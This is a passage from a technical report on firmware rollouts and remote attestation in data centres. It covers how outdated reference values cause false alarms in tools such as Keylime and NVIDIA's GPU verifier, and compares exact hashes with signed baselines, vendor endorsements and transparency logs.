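| Microsoft | Canary regions, pilot, then wider regions | None | Not described |
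| Oxide | One rack at a time | About 6 hours for 16 servers, 9 for 24 | Unclear |
| Cloudflare | At each server's monthly reboot | Up to about a month (inferred) | Not described |

When attestation failures rise during a rollout at Google, the system automatically stops the rollout and alerts the engineers. Google says that bugs in rollouts cause most of its attestation failures. Its repair system tries to reinstall the software on affected machines, and if that does not help, Google rolls the release back or ships a corrected one. The document describing this process dates from May 2024, so current practice may differ.

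Meta uses "maintenance trains" to upgrade its servers. It takes a small group of servers out of production, applies every available upgrade, returns them and moves on to the next group. Each train covers all capacity within a guaranteed time, but Meta does not publish that time or the group size. A slow upgrade can take several cycles. The train stops automatically when Meta runs out of spare capacity, and Meta runs emergency trains for urgent fixes.

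Meta (2025) reported that it tests servers for silent calculation errors during maintenance, such as firmware upgrades and repairs, and that these tests cover the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. This suggests that most servers leave production at least that often, but it doesn't show how long a firmware release takes to reach all of them.

Microsoft has published the most detailed sequence of stages, in *Advancing safe deployment practices*. A change to Azure goes from testing to a pair of canary regions, which host a limited set of customers and internal services. It then goes to a pilot on more varied hardware, including GPU servers, and then to one group of regions after another. Within a region, the change reaches one availability zone at a time. Central policies set a minimum waiting period, or "bake time", between stages, but Microsoft doesn't publish its length. The process covers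 all code and configuration changes, and the post doesn't discuss firmware separately. In an emergency, Microsoft can deploy a change to all of Azure at once, which would leave almost no time to correct a wrong reference value.

According to Microsoft's *Maintenance and updates*, maintenance that does not need a reboot proceeds one fault domain at a time and stops at any warning sign. A fault domain is a group of machines that share power and network equipment. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a service in each Azure cluster that compares every host with a policy and blocks hosts that fail until staff have investigated. Microsoft does not describe how that policy changes while a firmware release is spreading.

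Microsoft (2026) published scripts that update Secure Boot certificates on an organisation's own Windows machines. The scripts sort similar devices into "buckets" and update 1 device per bucket, then 2, then 4, doubling the number each wave. If the doubling continued without a cap, a bucket of 10,000 devices would need 14 waves, since 13 waves reach only 8,191. This matters for attestation because new Secure Boot keys change PCR 7.

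Version 2.1 of NVIDIA's NICo can roll out firmware across a site in phases, and operators can limit each phase to a chosen share of the eligible racks. It is unclear whether a phase can automatically wait for someone to approve new measured-boot values.

Oxide, which sells complete racks of servers, says in *System Update* that an unattended update takes about 6 hours for a rack of 16 servers and 9 hours for 24, or about 22.5 minutes per server. A Verifier for one such rack would need to accept both old and new values throughout the update and until the owner confirms the result. It is unclear how Oxide updates the reference values.

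Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 285 cities, updates firmware only when a server reboots. Howells explains in *Deploying firmware at Cloudflare-scale* that a boot script installs the wanted BIOS version if the server has a different one. Cloudflare reboots its entire fleet every month, or sooner for an urgent security problem. An ordinary release could therefore take up to a month to reach every server, and a Verifier for that fleet would need both the old and new reference values for at least that long.

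It is unclear what Amazon has published about staged firmware rollouts or the reference values that go with them.

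## What false alarms do outdated reference values cause?

A false alarm is a failed check on a machine whose firmware and software are legitimate. When the Verifier's reference values don't include a release, every machine that has installed it triggers a false alarm. Operators seldom publish how often this happens. The best public evidence comes from a 2025 experiment with Keylime and an NVIDIA advisory about GPUs that failed attestation after a repair.

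### Operating-system updates under Keylime

Keylime's Verifier repeatedly asks each machine for a signed copy of PCR 10, where Linux records the files it has measured, and compares those files with the runtime policy. According to Keylime's documentation, a machine enters a failed state if a file has been tampered with or is not listed in the policy. For example, a server that installs a security fix for a shared library fails soon after a program loads the new, unlisted version.

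Ruffin, Wang, Almasi and colleagues examined Keylime in practice in a 2025 case study. *PRA-TLS* summarises their experiments, in which unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail on machines that nobody had attacked. The researchers also identified five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade the file checks, so Keylime could also accept a compromised machine. The summary gives neither the length of the study nor the number of alarms, so it does not establish how often updates cause false alarms.

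The case study's remedy was to generate policies dynamically. *PRA-TLS* says this mitigated the problems but gives no figure for the improvement. A generated policy helps only if it covers the packages that machines install and reaches the Verifier before they install them. An update that the operator did not expect can break either condition.

Excluding frequently changing directories from the policy also reduces false alarms, but Keylime then misses anything that an intruder puts there.

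Keylime's boot checks are stricter still. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that if a policy is generated from a machine's event log, any change to the system, including a kernel update, will alter the boot process and make attestation fail.

The failure may come days after the update that caused it. Suppose an administrator generates the policy on Monday and the server installs a new kernel on Tuesday. The old kernel keeps running, so the boot measurements stay the same and the server keeps passing. On Friday it restarts into the new kernel and fails. An investigator who looks only at Friday's changes will miss Tuesday's update.

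The quickest way to repair the policy is to generate a new one from the failed machine and load it with the command Red Hat documents for changing the settings of a machine that Keylime already monitors. As with any captured value, this approves whatever is on the machine, including any software an intruder has installed. Generating the policy from a separate, freshly installed machine avoids this, provided the two machines have the same hardware and settings.

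Developers of these tools see the same gap. In the conference talk *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters (2025) said remote attestation needs, among other things, methods for handling system updates before it is feasible in practice. They also asked for easier policy generation and clearer attestation results.

### NVIDIA's repaired GPUs

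Reference values can go out of date even when nobody releases new firmware. NVIDIA's advisory on HBM3, the high-bandwidth memory in its Hopper GPUs such as the H100, describes a case. A GPU reaches this memory through many parallel channels, and one of them can become faulty. To reduce the number of GPUs returned for replacement, NVIDIA introduced a repair that permanently switches off the faulty channel and lets the rest of the GPU keep working.

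According to NVIDIA, the false alarm arises as follows:

1. Diagnostics that run before a return find the faulty channel.
2. The repair programs fuses to deactivate the channel.
3. The GPU goes on operating normally.
4. At the next attestation its measurements differ from those of an unrepaired GPU.
5. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, and attestation fails with a measurement mismatch.

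NVIDIA lists drivers 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113 as affected. The advisory's title stops at 550.90.12, so an operator on 550.113 who read only the title would wrongly conclude that they were unaffected. NVIDIA recommends upgrading to r550.127.05 or later, which handles repaired GPUs correctly.

The reference values were accurate when NVIDIA published them, and the GPU's firmware need not have changed since. But NVIDIA's repair added a legitimate hardware state that the Verifier's reference data did not yet include. The reference-value lag runs from the day the first repaired GPU enters service until the Verifier accepts repaired GPUs, which never happens for an operator who stays on an affected driver.

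It is unclear whether the information was missing from the driver or from its manifest. NVIDIA attributes the failures to the drivers, but its advisory lists those drivers by their RIM identifiers, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.54.14. In either case, the recommended fix is a driver upgrade, and the new driver has its own manifest. An operator with a fixed list of approved drivers therefore has to add the newer release to stop false alarms on the older one.

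Alarms from memory faults are harder to explain than those from a rollout. When a firmware manifest is late, many machines fail in the same way at about the same time, and the operator's records show an update that day. Memory faults occur one at a time on unrelated machines. The operator sees a single GPU fail, although it has the same driver and VBIOS as its neighbours and no recent update, and tampering with one GPU might look the same.

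NVIDIA states that failures caused by the repair are not a security vulnerability, and suggests that operators refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm the cause. The advisory can't confirm the cause for a particular GPU, though, because it applies to every Hopper GPU on those drivers, repaired or not. A record of the repair would be better evidence. Without one, the operator can upgrade the driver and attest again. A GPU that failed because of the repair should then pass, so another failure would suggest a different cause.

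### Telling the causes apart

An investigator needs to know which of several faults produced an alarm. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the individual results its verifier returns, helps identify some of them. The table omits the prefix "x-nvidia-gpu-" from the result names.

| Cause | What has happened | NVIDIA claims that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing manifest | The manifest exists, but the Verifier cannot fetch or use it | driver-rim-fetched or vbios-rim-fetched is false, or the manifest's certificate has expired |
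| Unlisted release | The vendor has not yet published values for this release | driver-rim-fetched or vbios-rim-fetched is false |
| Legitimate hardware change | A repair or replacement altered the measurements | measres is "fail" |
| Broken log or report | The machine recorded or sent its measurements wrongly | attestation-report-parsed or attestation-report-signature-verified is false |
| Real tampering | Someone altered the firmware or forged the report | measres is "fail", or the report's signature or nonce is wrong |

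No claim in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* belongs to real tampering alone. Several do narrow the search.

A failed manifest lookup can mean that the manifest service is down or that the release is too new. Comparing results across the fleet usually shows which. If GPUs on old releases also fail, the service or the connection to it is probably at fault. If only GPUs on one new driver fail, that driver's manifest is probably missing. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats failed manifest lookups as one of the main classes of error, alongside invalid or corrupted reports.

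An operator should not pass a GPU just because its manifest is missing. Without a manifest, the Verifier has nothing to compare the GPU's measurements with, so it cannot tell whether they are correct. If an intruder could make a machine report a driver version that does not exist, that machine would fail in the same way as one that had updated early.

A measurement mismatch looks more suspicious than a missing manifest and deserves more attention. NVIDIA's software looks up manifests by the version that the GPU reports, so an unpublished release normally fails at the lookup. A mismatch after a successful lookup means that the GPU reports a published version but not the measurements expected for it. The repaired Hopper GPUs seem to have failed this way even though the repair was harmless, since NVIDIA's manifests for those drivers existed and the error was a mismatch.

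The most useful detail at this point is which measurements differ. If only fuse-dependent values had changed, an investigator would suspect a repair first. Version 1.0 of the claims from NVIDIA's remote verifier lists each mismatched index with its reported and expected values. The claim lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't include this information.

Version 3.0 identifies faults in the manifest itself more precisely. In version 2.0, a false result for the driver manifest's signature could mean a badly formed file, an untrusted or revoked certificate, a bad signature or the wrong driver version. Version 3.0 reports the version match separately and gives each certificate's expiry date, status and any reason for revocation, so an operator can see when a manifest has merely expired.

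A fixed list inside the Verifier's software can go out of date and cause false alarms, just as a missing hash can. For example, NVIDIA describes the architecture claim as true when the GPU is an Ampere or Hopper model. A check that followed this description literally would fail the newer Blackwell GPUs in a DGX B300, though presumably only the description is out of date.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for the Python software lists corruption, tampering, and a software bug in the device as possible reasons for a bad signature on a report. NVIDIA advises fetching the report again and repeating the check. A new reference value will not help, because the Verifier cannot trust measurements in a report whose signature is wrong. The same goes for a wrong nonce, which suggests an old or misdirected report.

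On servers with a TPM, the equivalent fault is an event log that does not reproduce the signed PCR values, which is also what a Verifier sees when an intruder has edited the log. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, a post on the mjg59 blog, describes how to work out what one such board had measured. The board's TPM shared a bus with the chip that stores the firmware, and the board had a connector for reprogramming that chip. A logic analyser attached to the connector could therefore record each measurement the firmware sent to the TPM during boot. This needs physical access to a board and a good deal of patience, but an operator might only have to do it once per server model if the firmware makes the same mistake on every unit.

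Even when an event log replays correctly, its labels may be false. Ryan Hurst points out in the Unmitigated Risk post that an event's type and description are not part of its hash, so an intruder can change them without affecting the signed PCR. An investigator who sees an unknown hash labelled as a vendor's firmware update therefore cannot rely on the label. Hurst also reports that Intel's CSME, a management processor inside Intel's chipsets, adds measurements that outsiders cannot evaluate without Intel's proprietary documentation, so a change in one of them is hard to classify.

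Other products do this sorting more coarsely. VMware's virtualisation software has separate error messages for a missing TPM, for Secure Boot being off and for a software version that the attestation service cannot identify. For an unidentified version, VMware suggests importing information about the host's base image, which is right for a new release but not for a compromised host.

Red Hat's sample output for Keylime includes another useful clue, the machine's history. In one example, the machine passed five checks and then failed because a file was not in the allowlist. The last good check came two seconds before the failure, so an administrator could search the records for a change in that interval. In the other example, the value of PCR 0 was invalid and the machine had never passed. A wrong or incomplete policy is the more likely explanation there, although a machine could also arrive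 already compromised.

### Meta's failure-analysis service

Meta tried to automate this work with *AttestationFailureAnalysisService*, an open-source project that produces machine-readable reports on why an attestation failed. Without it, according to the project's documentation, a person has to find out what went wrong, decide whether to involve the security team, work out a fix, apply it and restart the process.

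It works by running a set of small programs called analyzers, each of which tests for a particular explanation. One request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the evidence it has, such as a copy of the machine's firmware, and lists the analyzers to run. It sends each file once, even if several analyzers need it, because a firmware image can be 64 MiB.
2. The server prepares the inputs. Given a firmware version number, it can fetch the original image for that version and line it up with the copy from the machine. This is slow, so the server does it once and shares the result.
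3. The server runs all the analyzers at the same time.
4. It gathers their reports, stores them and returns them to the client.

Comparing a server's firmware with the vendor's original image gives more information than checking a list of hashes. If a server has an unlisted PCR 0 but its firmware is identical to the vendor's image for that version, the likely cause is a missing reference value. If the images differ, an analyzer can show where. An intruder might supply a clean copy of the firmware, but the measurements calculated from that copy should not match the signed PCR.

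The method requires the operator to keep an archive of original images, indexed by version, and to add each release to it. If the archive lagged behind the rollout, the analyzers would have nothing to compare.

Facebook described the service's code as a generic template with simple examples. Each company would replace the examples with its own analyzers and connections to device records and firmware storage. The analyzers cannot use each other's results, a simplification that the developers hoped to remove in a second version. It is unclear how many failures Facebook resolved with the service.

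Facebook archived the repository on 11 July 2023 and pointed users to a successor, attestation-sdk. Its documentation appears under the name immune-gmbh and carries a 2023 Meta copyright notice. It is unclear how much development has continued since 2023. One report format in Meta (2023) combines firmware comparison results with PCR measurements in both SHA-1 and SHA-256, so an investigator can check the explanation against what the TPM signed. Both versions cover a server's host firmware, so an operator would need separate analyzers for GPUs.

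### Why most alarms can be false

Even a small share of honest machines with unlisted firmware can outnumber the machines that someone has attacked. Let N be the number of machines, T the number that someone has tampered with and u the share of honest machines whose firmware is not on the list. If the Verifier catches every tampered machine, then

share of alarms that are real = T / (T + u × (N − T))

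Suppose 5 machines in a fleet of 100,000 have tampered firmware, and an investigator needs half an hour per alarm. The table uses these inputs, all of which are invented.

| Honest machines with unlisted firmware | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that a given alarm is real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 401 | 1,003 hours |
| 0.5% | 500 | 5 | 1 in 101 | 253 hours |
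| 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 1 in 21 | 53 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5 | 1 in 3 | 8 hours |

The Verifier detects tampering equally well in every row, and only the completeness of its list differs. At 2%, ten investigators working eight hours a day would need more than twelve working days to check the 2,005 alarms. At 0.01%, one person could check all 15 in a day.

Investigators with 2,005 alarms probably won't check them all. If they checked 100 at random, they would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of the five tampered machines. Nearly all the alarms they checked would be harmless, and after closing that many, they would likely examine the next one less carefully. An operator may be tempted to switch on a permissive mode like NICo's, which would pass the five tampered machines along with the rest. In a fleet where nobody has tampered with anything, every alarm is false, but investigators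 can't know that in advance.

The arithmetic is too pessimistic for a rollout because it counts each alarm as a separate investigation. If 2,000 machines installed the same firmware release, they should all report the same unlisted hash, so investigators need to check only once whether that hash is legitimate. Once the vendor confirms it, all 2,000 alarms can be cleared, leaving the five real ones.

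Grouping works less well early in a rollout. When only 20 servers have the new firmware, a group of 20 identical hashes is not obviously different from a group of 5 that share the same implant. Grouping also works badly when uncompromised machines differ from each other, as with PCR 1 values that depend on boot order. If 500 servers have 400 different values, investigators still have about 400 values to explain. Repaired GPUs may cause the same problem on a smaller scale if the measurement depends on which memory channel the repair switched off.

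Counting failed checks instead of machines makes a problem look much larger than it is. NICo's scout program retries every minute, so one untampered machine can fail 1,440 times a day, and 2,000 of them can fail 2.88 million times. An operator needs to merge repeated failures from the same machine before judging the scale of a problem.

Operators may be able to clear old alarms by rechecking stored Evidence. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a project with IBM that lets an operator replay past attestations for an audit and run "what if" attestations. If an operator can recheck the Evidence behind the 2,005 alarms against an updated list, about 2,000 should pass, leaving the five that need a person's attention. Until then, though, the operator has to keep untampered machines out of service or leave tampered ones running.

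### How quickly an alarm cuts a machine off

A Verifier can act on an alarm much faster than anyone can investigate it. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measured Keylime's response time on servers that encrypted their traffic to each other. In a simulated attack, a server ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime could detect such a violation in under one second. It then had the other servers revoke the affected server's encryption key. About three seconds after the process began, the server had lost its connections and could not rejoin the network. Keylime can also revoke the keys for a server's encrypted disks.

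The result in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) is reassuring for a tenant worried about intruders, but it did not depend on the script being harmful. A maintenance script that an administrator forgot to list, or a program from an unlisted update, would have had the same effect.

In the earlier example of a late manifest, the new reference values took 41 hours to reach the Verifier. If the Verifier had checked the first updated machine at once and cut it off within three seconds, the machine would have been unavailable for nearly all 41 hours. If 2,000 machines had updated at the start of that period, the operator would have lost about 82,000 machine-hours. These figures can understate the harm to a large computing job, which may stop if it loses even one machine.

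Cutting machines off more slowly would reduce the disruption from false alarms, but it would also give an intruder more time. An operator could vary the response according to the evidence. A forged signature could justify immediate isolation, since outdated reference values can't cause one. When many machines report the same new hash during a planned rollout, the operator could pause the rollout and keep sensitive work off those machines until the vendor confirms the value.

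Some operators already connect alarms to repairs, as Google does with its automatic reinstallation. In *Automated Bare-Metal Remediation*, Ajah and Zantedeschi of Cloudflare propose a "self-healing" process that links attestation to firmware repair. They are adapting it with the company's hardware suppliers.

Automatic repair works well against a real implant, but it can make an outdated list more troublesome. If the repair reinstalls the new, unlisted release, the machine fails the check again. If it reinstalls the old release, the machine passes but loses whatever the update fixed. If a boot script then installs the intended version at the next restart, as Cloudflare's does for the BIOS, the machine can alternate between the two until someone corrects the list.

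## Can a verifier accept new firmware without storing a hash for every release?

A Verifier can accept new firmware without a stored hash for every release if it checks a property that old and new releases share, such as who signed them. It then needs no new entry before the first machine updates, so the reference-value lag can fall to zero. However, this check reveals less about what each machine is running, and the Verifier must trust whoever controls that property.

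With exact matching, the Verifier needs at least one new entry for every release (24 in the earlier example if it stores combinations of PCR values). The difficulty is getting each entry in time. Storage is not a problem, since a DGX B300 needs only about 25 new entries a year.

In the Unmitigated Risk post, Ryan Hurst ranks exact matching as the strongest check and the one that takes the most work to operate. He ranks a policy over event-log entries second, a signed baseline third, and checking only the TPM's identity last. The identity check identifies the machine but gives no information about its firmware.

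### Rules about event-log entries

An event-log policy is a set of rules about individual entries in a machine's boot log. The Verifier first replays the log against the signed PCR values, then applies the rules. Intel Trust Authority, Google Cloud Attestation and Azure Attestation all check properties of the log instead of comparing final PCR values, according to Hurst.

The cost of a new release depends on the rule. Suppose a server installs a new kernel:

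| Rule | Result after the update |
|---|---|
| Secure Boot must be on | Passes |
| A key on the approved list must have signed the kernel | Passes if the supplier used the same key |
| The kernel's hash must be on the approved list | Fails until someone adds the new hash |

Only the last rule ties the Verifier to a particular release.

Rules work best on entries that contain the data behind the hash, such as the Secure Boot setting, because the Verifier can hash that data and compare the result with the logged digest. Entries for firmware images still need a list of hashes. Hurst reports that their descriptions often give only a memory address and a size. Some of Intel's Boot Guard measurements, which cover the earliest firmware, use methods that Intel discloses only under a confidentiality agreement.

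A rule that accepts any BIOS from version 1.7 upwards would pass version 1.8 without a new entry, but it is safe only if something that ran earlier measured the BIOS code and the Verifier also checks that measurement. The firmware itself often writes its version into the log, so without that check a modified copy of version 1.5 could record "1.8" and pass.

The approach also requires trusting the software that interprets the log, and the Verifier's developers need to know each vendor's event formats. Hurst would like a shared library that translates the Dell, HP, Lenovo and Intel formats into a single format. As of April 2026, he knew of no such library in use at scale.

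### Signed baselines

A baseline is a set of PCR values that someone has approved and signed. The Verifier stores the signer's public key and accepts any values with a valid signature from that key. For a new BIOS, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. The security team updates a test server and records its PCR values.
2. It signs those values.
3. It sends the signed baseline to each server along with the update.
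4. Each server presents the baseline with its Evidence, and the Verifier checks the signature and compares the values.

The release adds no work for the Verifier, but it shifts the work to the security team, which still has to sign a baseline for every valid combination.

A TPM can apply the same rule by itself. On some machines, the TPM releases the disk-encryption key only when the PCRs hold certain values, so a firmware update would lock the owner out. A TPM feature called PolicyAuthorize ties the key to a signer instead, and the TPM accepts any PCR values that the signer has approved.

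WhatsApp uses signed reference values in a service that summarises private messages. The phone sends the messages to a Meta language model running in confidential virtual machines (VMs), whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the host's operator from reading it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the service for Meta (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). The phone receives a measurement of the VM's software image and compares it with the expected hash in a "transparency proof", which also contains a signature from Cloudflare. Meta can therefore change the image without changing the app.

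The reviewers found that a signed hash alone was not enough. The first version of the proof had no freshness check, so an attacker could have kept using an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. It also did not identify the type of software, so one kind of image could have passed as another. Meta has since added a timestamp and a type label. With the timestamp, Cloudflare presumably has to sign new proofs even for an image that has not changed.

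### The signer's identity and a minimum version

A cloud provider supplies the firmware that starts a confidential VM and can replace that firmware at any time, but the customer wants to check it. Microsoft and Google both sign statements that let the customer accept new releases automatically.

Azure runs confidential containers inside a small "utility VM" and gives each container a signed file with the VM's expected measurement. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for services that run on several protected machines. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, named after AMD's technology for confidential VMs, describes how CCF checks the utility VM. The expected measurement must match the one in the processor's signed report, and a new machine can join the service only if its file has the same issuer.

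Code that Microsoft wrote for a development version of CCF 5.0 contains the full rule. An endorsement passes if all of these hold:

- its issuer is on the built-in list;
- its "feed", a name for the product, matches the one listed with that issuer;
- its SVN is at least the listed minimum.

A new release signed by the same issuer for the same feed passes immediately. The signed file can come from an untrusted source, such as the machine being verified, because the signature protects it from tampering. The Verifier doesn't poll a manifest service, so it isn't affected if one goes down.

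In that version, the minimum SVN was 0 for both listed products, so the rule could not reject an old release. Somebody has to raise the minimum after each security fix. The code also writes the minimum as text. If it compares SVNs as text too, "10" sorts before "9", and a minimum of 9 would reject a release with SVN 10. A Verifier's developer should convert the values to numbers before comparing them.

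CCF applies this signature-based rule only to Microsoft's part of the software, which the service does not control. For the customer's own containers, it stores the exact hash of a security policy, and adding a new container image requires a formal proposal to trust the new hash.

The processor's report can also include the signer's identity. According to *Attestation configuration*, documentation from the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, Azure signs an identity block for each of these VMs, and AMD's report includes a hash of the matching public key.

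Google publishes signed "launch endorsements" for all its official VM firmware in a public storage bucket, according to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* gives the procedure, which a Verifier could combine with a minimum SVN:

1. It reads the firmware measurement from the processor's signed report.
2. It uses that measurement as a file name to download the endorsement.
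3. It checks Google's signature, using a Google root certificate that it already trusts.
4. It confirms that the endorsement lists the measurement.
5. It compares the SVN in the endorsement with its own minimum.

One release can have several measurements, because the measurement depends on the number of virtual processors on AMD machines and on the amount of memory on Intel ones. A Verifier with its own list would need an entry for each VM size. With this procedure, a Verifier needs one download per measurement for a new release.

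Google also keeps PCR 0 the same when it upgrades this firmware, so updates don't block customers' workloads. A Verifier that checks PCR 0 therefore raises no false alarms when Google releases new firmware, but it needs the processor's own measurement to tell one release from another.

Microsoft and Google use different file formats, so a Verifier for both clouds needs two parsers. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), an individual draft, would put endorsements for AMD machines into CoRIM files.

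A minimum SVN helps only if a machine cannot report a false number. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key Certificate Definition* calls the number a security patch level and describes it as protection against rollback. AMD builds the numbers for its security processor and microcode into the report-signing key. As Bakos Lang and colleagues explain, the chip derives that key from a factory secret and the version numbers of the firmware it loaded. A chip with old firmware therefore has a different key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the old versions. The Verifier still has to check those versions, and the review found that the WhatsApp client did not.

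### Signatures on individual files

Operating systems have the same problem, with many more files. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021) proposed the Trusted Software Repository (TSR) in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*. The results are dated because the tests used a 2019-era version of Alpine Linux and an early form of Intel's protected memory, but few other proposals include such detailed measurements.

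TSR builds on a 2015 idea from Berger and others. Linux's IMA log can include a signature next to each file's hash, so the Verifier can check every signature with one public key and needs no list of hashes. Two things had prevented this from working in practice. Linux distributions would have had to change how they build packages, and many had not agreed to. Some packages also run installation scripts that change configuration files, which then have no valid signature.

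TSR sits between the distribution's servers and the machines:

1. It reads the package index from 2f + 1 mirrors (copies of the distribution's repository) and accepts the version on which at least f + 1 agree. With f = 2, for example, three of five mirrors have to agree, so two malicious mirrors cannot pass off an old index as current.
2. It rewrites the installation scripts so that their results are predictable.
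3. It signs each file in the package, and the configuration files that the scripts will produce.
4. Machines install from TSR as though it were an ordinary mirror. IMA adds the signatures to its log, and the Verifier checks them.

The second step had to handle 201 packages that add users or groups, because the order of installation affects the resulting files. TSR makes each of these packages' scripts create all the users and groups that any package might need, in one fixed order, so the files are the same on every machine.

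The signing key never leaves an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel processors protect even from the computer's administrator. Ozga and colleagues kept it there because leaked signing keys for Linux distributions had affected millions of users.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Alpine packages that TSR supports | 99.76% (all but 28) |
| Size of the whole repository | 3,110 MB, up 3.6% from 3,000 MB |
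| Average time to install an update | 141 ms, against 110 ms from an ordinary mirror |
| Time to prepare one package | Median 11 ms, maximum 30 seconds |
| Time to prepare the whole repository | 13 minutes, or 30 with downloads |
| Slowdown from the enclave, whole repository | 1.43 times (13.6 minutes against 9.5) |
| Time to agree on an index from nine mirrors on three continents | About 2.2 seconds |

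These drawbacks are small. An updated package usually waits milliseconds or seconds for TSR, whereas the late manifest in the earlier example took 41 hours to arrive. One of the 28 unsupported packages generates a random key during installation, and nobody can sign that key in advance.

The results are less informative about security. Ozga and colleagues excluded side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by observing how a processor behaves, and Hurst reports that in March 2026 researchers extracted an important SGX key from one family of Intel chips. A Verifier that checks only signatures would also accept an old library with a known flaw if TSR had ever signed it. TSR covers files that Linux loads, so it does not cover the BIOS or GPU firmware.

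### What a signature gives up

A verifier that checks signatures with a public key, instead of comparing firmware to a fixed list of hashes, accepts every file the key's owner has signed or will ever sign. It also accepts anything a thief signs with a stolen copy of the private key.

A thief who steals a vendor's signing key can sign a firmware implant and write an endorsement that gives it an SVN of 99, so no realistic minimum SVN will exclude it. The vendor can revoke the key, but then every genuine release signed with it also fails verification until the vendor signs it again.

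Microsoft (2025) reports that attackers have repeatedly distributed malicious updates by compromising build systems as well as by stealing certificates. When an attacker controls the build system, the vendor's own process signs the malicious code. A vendor could also sign a special build for a single customer.

The signature scheme itself can also fail. Google found that AMD processors validated microcode signatures with an insecure hash (CVE-2024-56161), which made forgery feasible. Requiring a minimum version still helped. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, forged updates could load only while the processor was running, after it had derived its report-signing key, so a Verifier could exclude them by requiring a key for a patched microcode level.

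Exact matching shares some of this weakness if the Verifier loads manifests automatically, because someone who steals the key a vendor uses to sign manifests can add an implant's hash to the list. This attack is harder, though, because the thief has to deliver a manifest to the Verifier, where it stays on file and an administrator can examine it. If the vendor signs firmware with a different key, the thief also needs that key to get the implant past the device's own signature check.

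A Verifier that relies on signatures should still record every measurement it accepts. If a release later turns out to be malicious, the operator can then find the machines that ran it.

### Public logs of released measurements

A transparency log is a public record to which its operator can only add entries. If the Verifier accepts only releases that appear in the log, anyone who steals the signing key has to publish the hash of their malicious firmware before using it.

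Logs normally use a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the combined value is

root = H( H(A || B) || H(C || D) )

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies D and H(A || B). The Verifier computes H(C || D), joins it to H(A || B), hashes the result and compares it with the signed root. The proof grows slowly with the log, reaching 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, for about a million entries. If the operator alters or removes an old entry, the root changes, and anyone who kept the old root can demand an explanation.

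Microsoft announced a preview of such a service, Signing Transparency, in November 2025. It works as follows:

1. A developer signs a piece of software or firmware and sends the signed file to the service.
2. The service checks the signature and the signer against its policy.
3. It adds an entry to the log, including the file's hash and the signer's identity.
4. It returns a receipt with the proof and its own signature.

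The receipt can travel with the firmware, so the Verifier can check it without contacting the log.

Microsoft claims that attackers with a stolen key "cannot cover their tracks". That is true only if the Verifier requires a receipt and somebody reads the log. Even then, an implant passes until the vendor withdraws its approval and Verifiers learn of the withdrawal. Suppose an attacker logs an implant at 09:00 on Monday. The vendor compares the log with its own release records at midnight, 15 hours later, and takes 3 hours to confirm the problem and withdraw the entry's approval. If Verifiers fetch withdrawals once a day, the implant can pass for up to 15 + 3 + 24 = 42 hours.

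The vendor is best placed to spot a false entry because it knows what it has released. Outsiders can notice two different hashes for the same version, or a release that no customer has heard of. If they suspect the vendor, they also need the firmware file and preferably the source code.

It also matters who runs the log. Microsoft operates Signing Transparency in protected hardware and commissioned an outside review of it. That review, IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), says the service is meant to let third parties validate where deployed software came from. When Microsoft logs its own software, outsiders still need to keep their own copies of the log's roots to detect whether it has been rewritten.

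WhatsApp's service is less transparent than its terminology suggested. Its design documents referred to "inclusion proofs", but Bakos Lang and colleagues saw no sign of an append-only log behind them. Instead, Cloudflare signed the hashes and published them on a server. Meta would still need Cloudflare's cooperation to make secret changes, which makes them harder, but a signed list alone does not prove that nobody has removed an entry. According to the reviewers, anyone who accepts certain terms can obtain the VM and container images. The language model and its prompts are available only under a confidentiality agreement, although their hashes are public.

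Red Hat's design for durable attestation in Keylime records signatures on attestation policies in Rekor, a tamper-resistant ledger from the open-source project Sigstore. As a result, nobody can later change what counted as legitimate on a given day, not even the people who wrote the policy. The ledger also records which signing key belongs to which TPM. The machines' Evidence doesn't need this protection because the TPM has already signed it.

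This design can also work when reference values arrive late, because an auditor can judge the stored Evidence afterwards. But a compromised machine keeps running until the audit. Durable attestation was experimental when Red Hat described it in 2023, and it is unclear how widely operators use it now.

| Case | What becomes public | When it has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Signing Transparency | The file's hash and the signer's identity | Before the service issues a receipt |
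| WhatsApp | The hashes that Cloudflare signs | Before phones accept a new image |
| Keylime durable attestation | Signatures on policies and key registrations | Before anyone can replay the Evidence |

In each case, the record must be published before the check can run. It is unclear how soon Meta releases the WhatsApp images after Cloudflare signs their hashes.

Logs for software are already common. Hurst cites those for Go programming language modules and for Google's Pixel phone factory images. He argues for a similar log of reference measurements, but server manufacturers would have to publish their measurements first, and most do not.

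### The case for exact hashes

Exact matching is the only approach here in which the Verifier decides in advance precisely what may run. Hurst considers it practical where one software image always produces one measurement, as in AWS Nitro Enclaves or Intel SGX. GPU firmware has some of the same advantages because a GPU reports its measurements separately.

Hashes become more valuable when other people can reproduce them. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, down to the last bit. An outside verifier could then work as follows:

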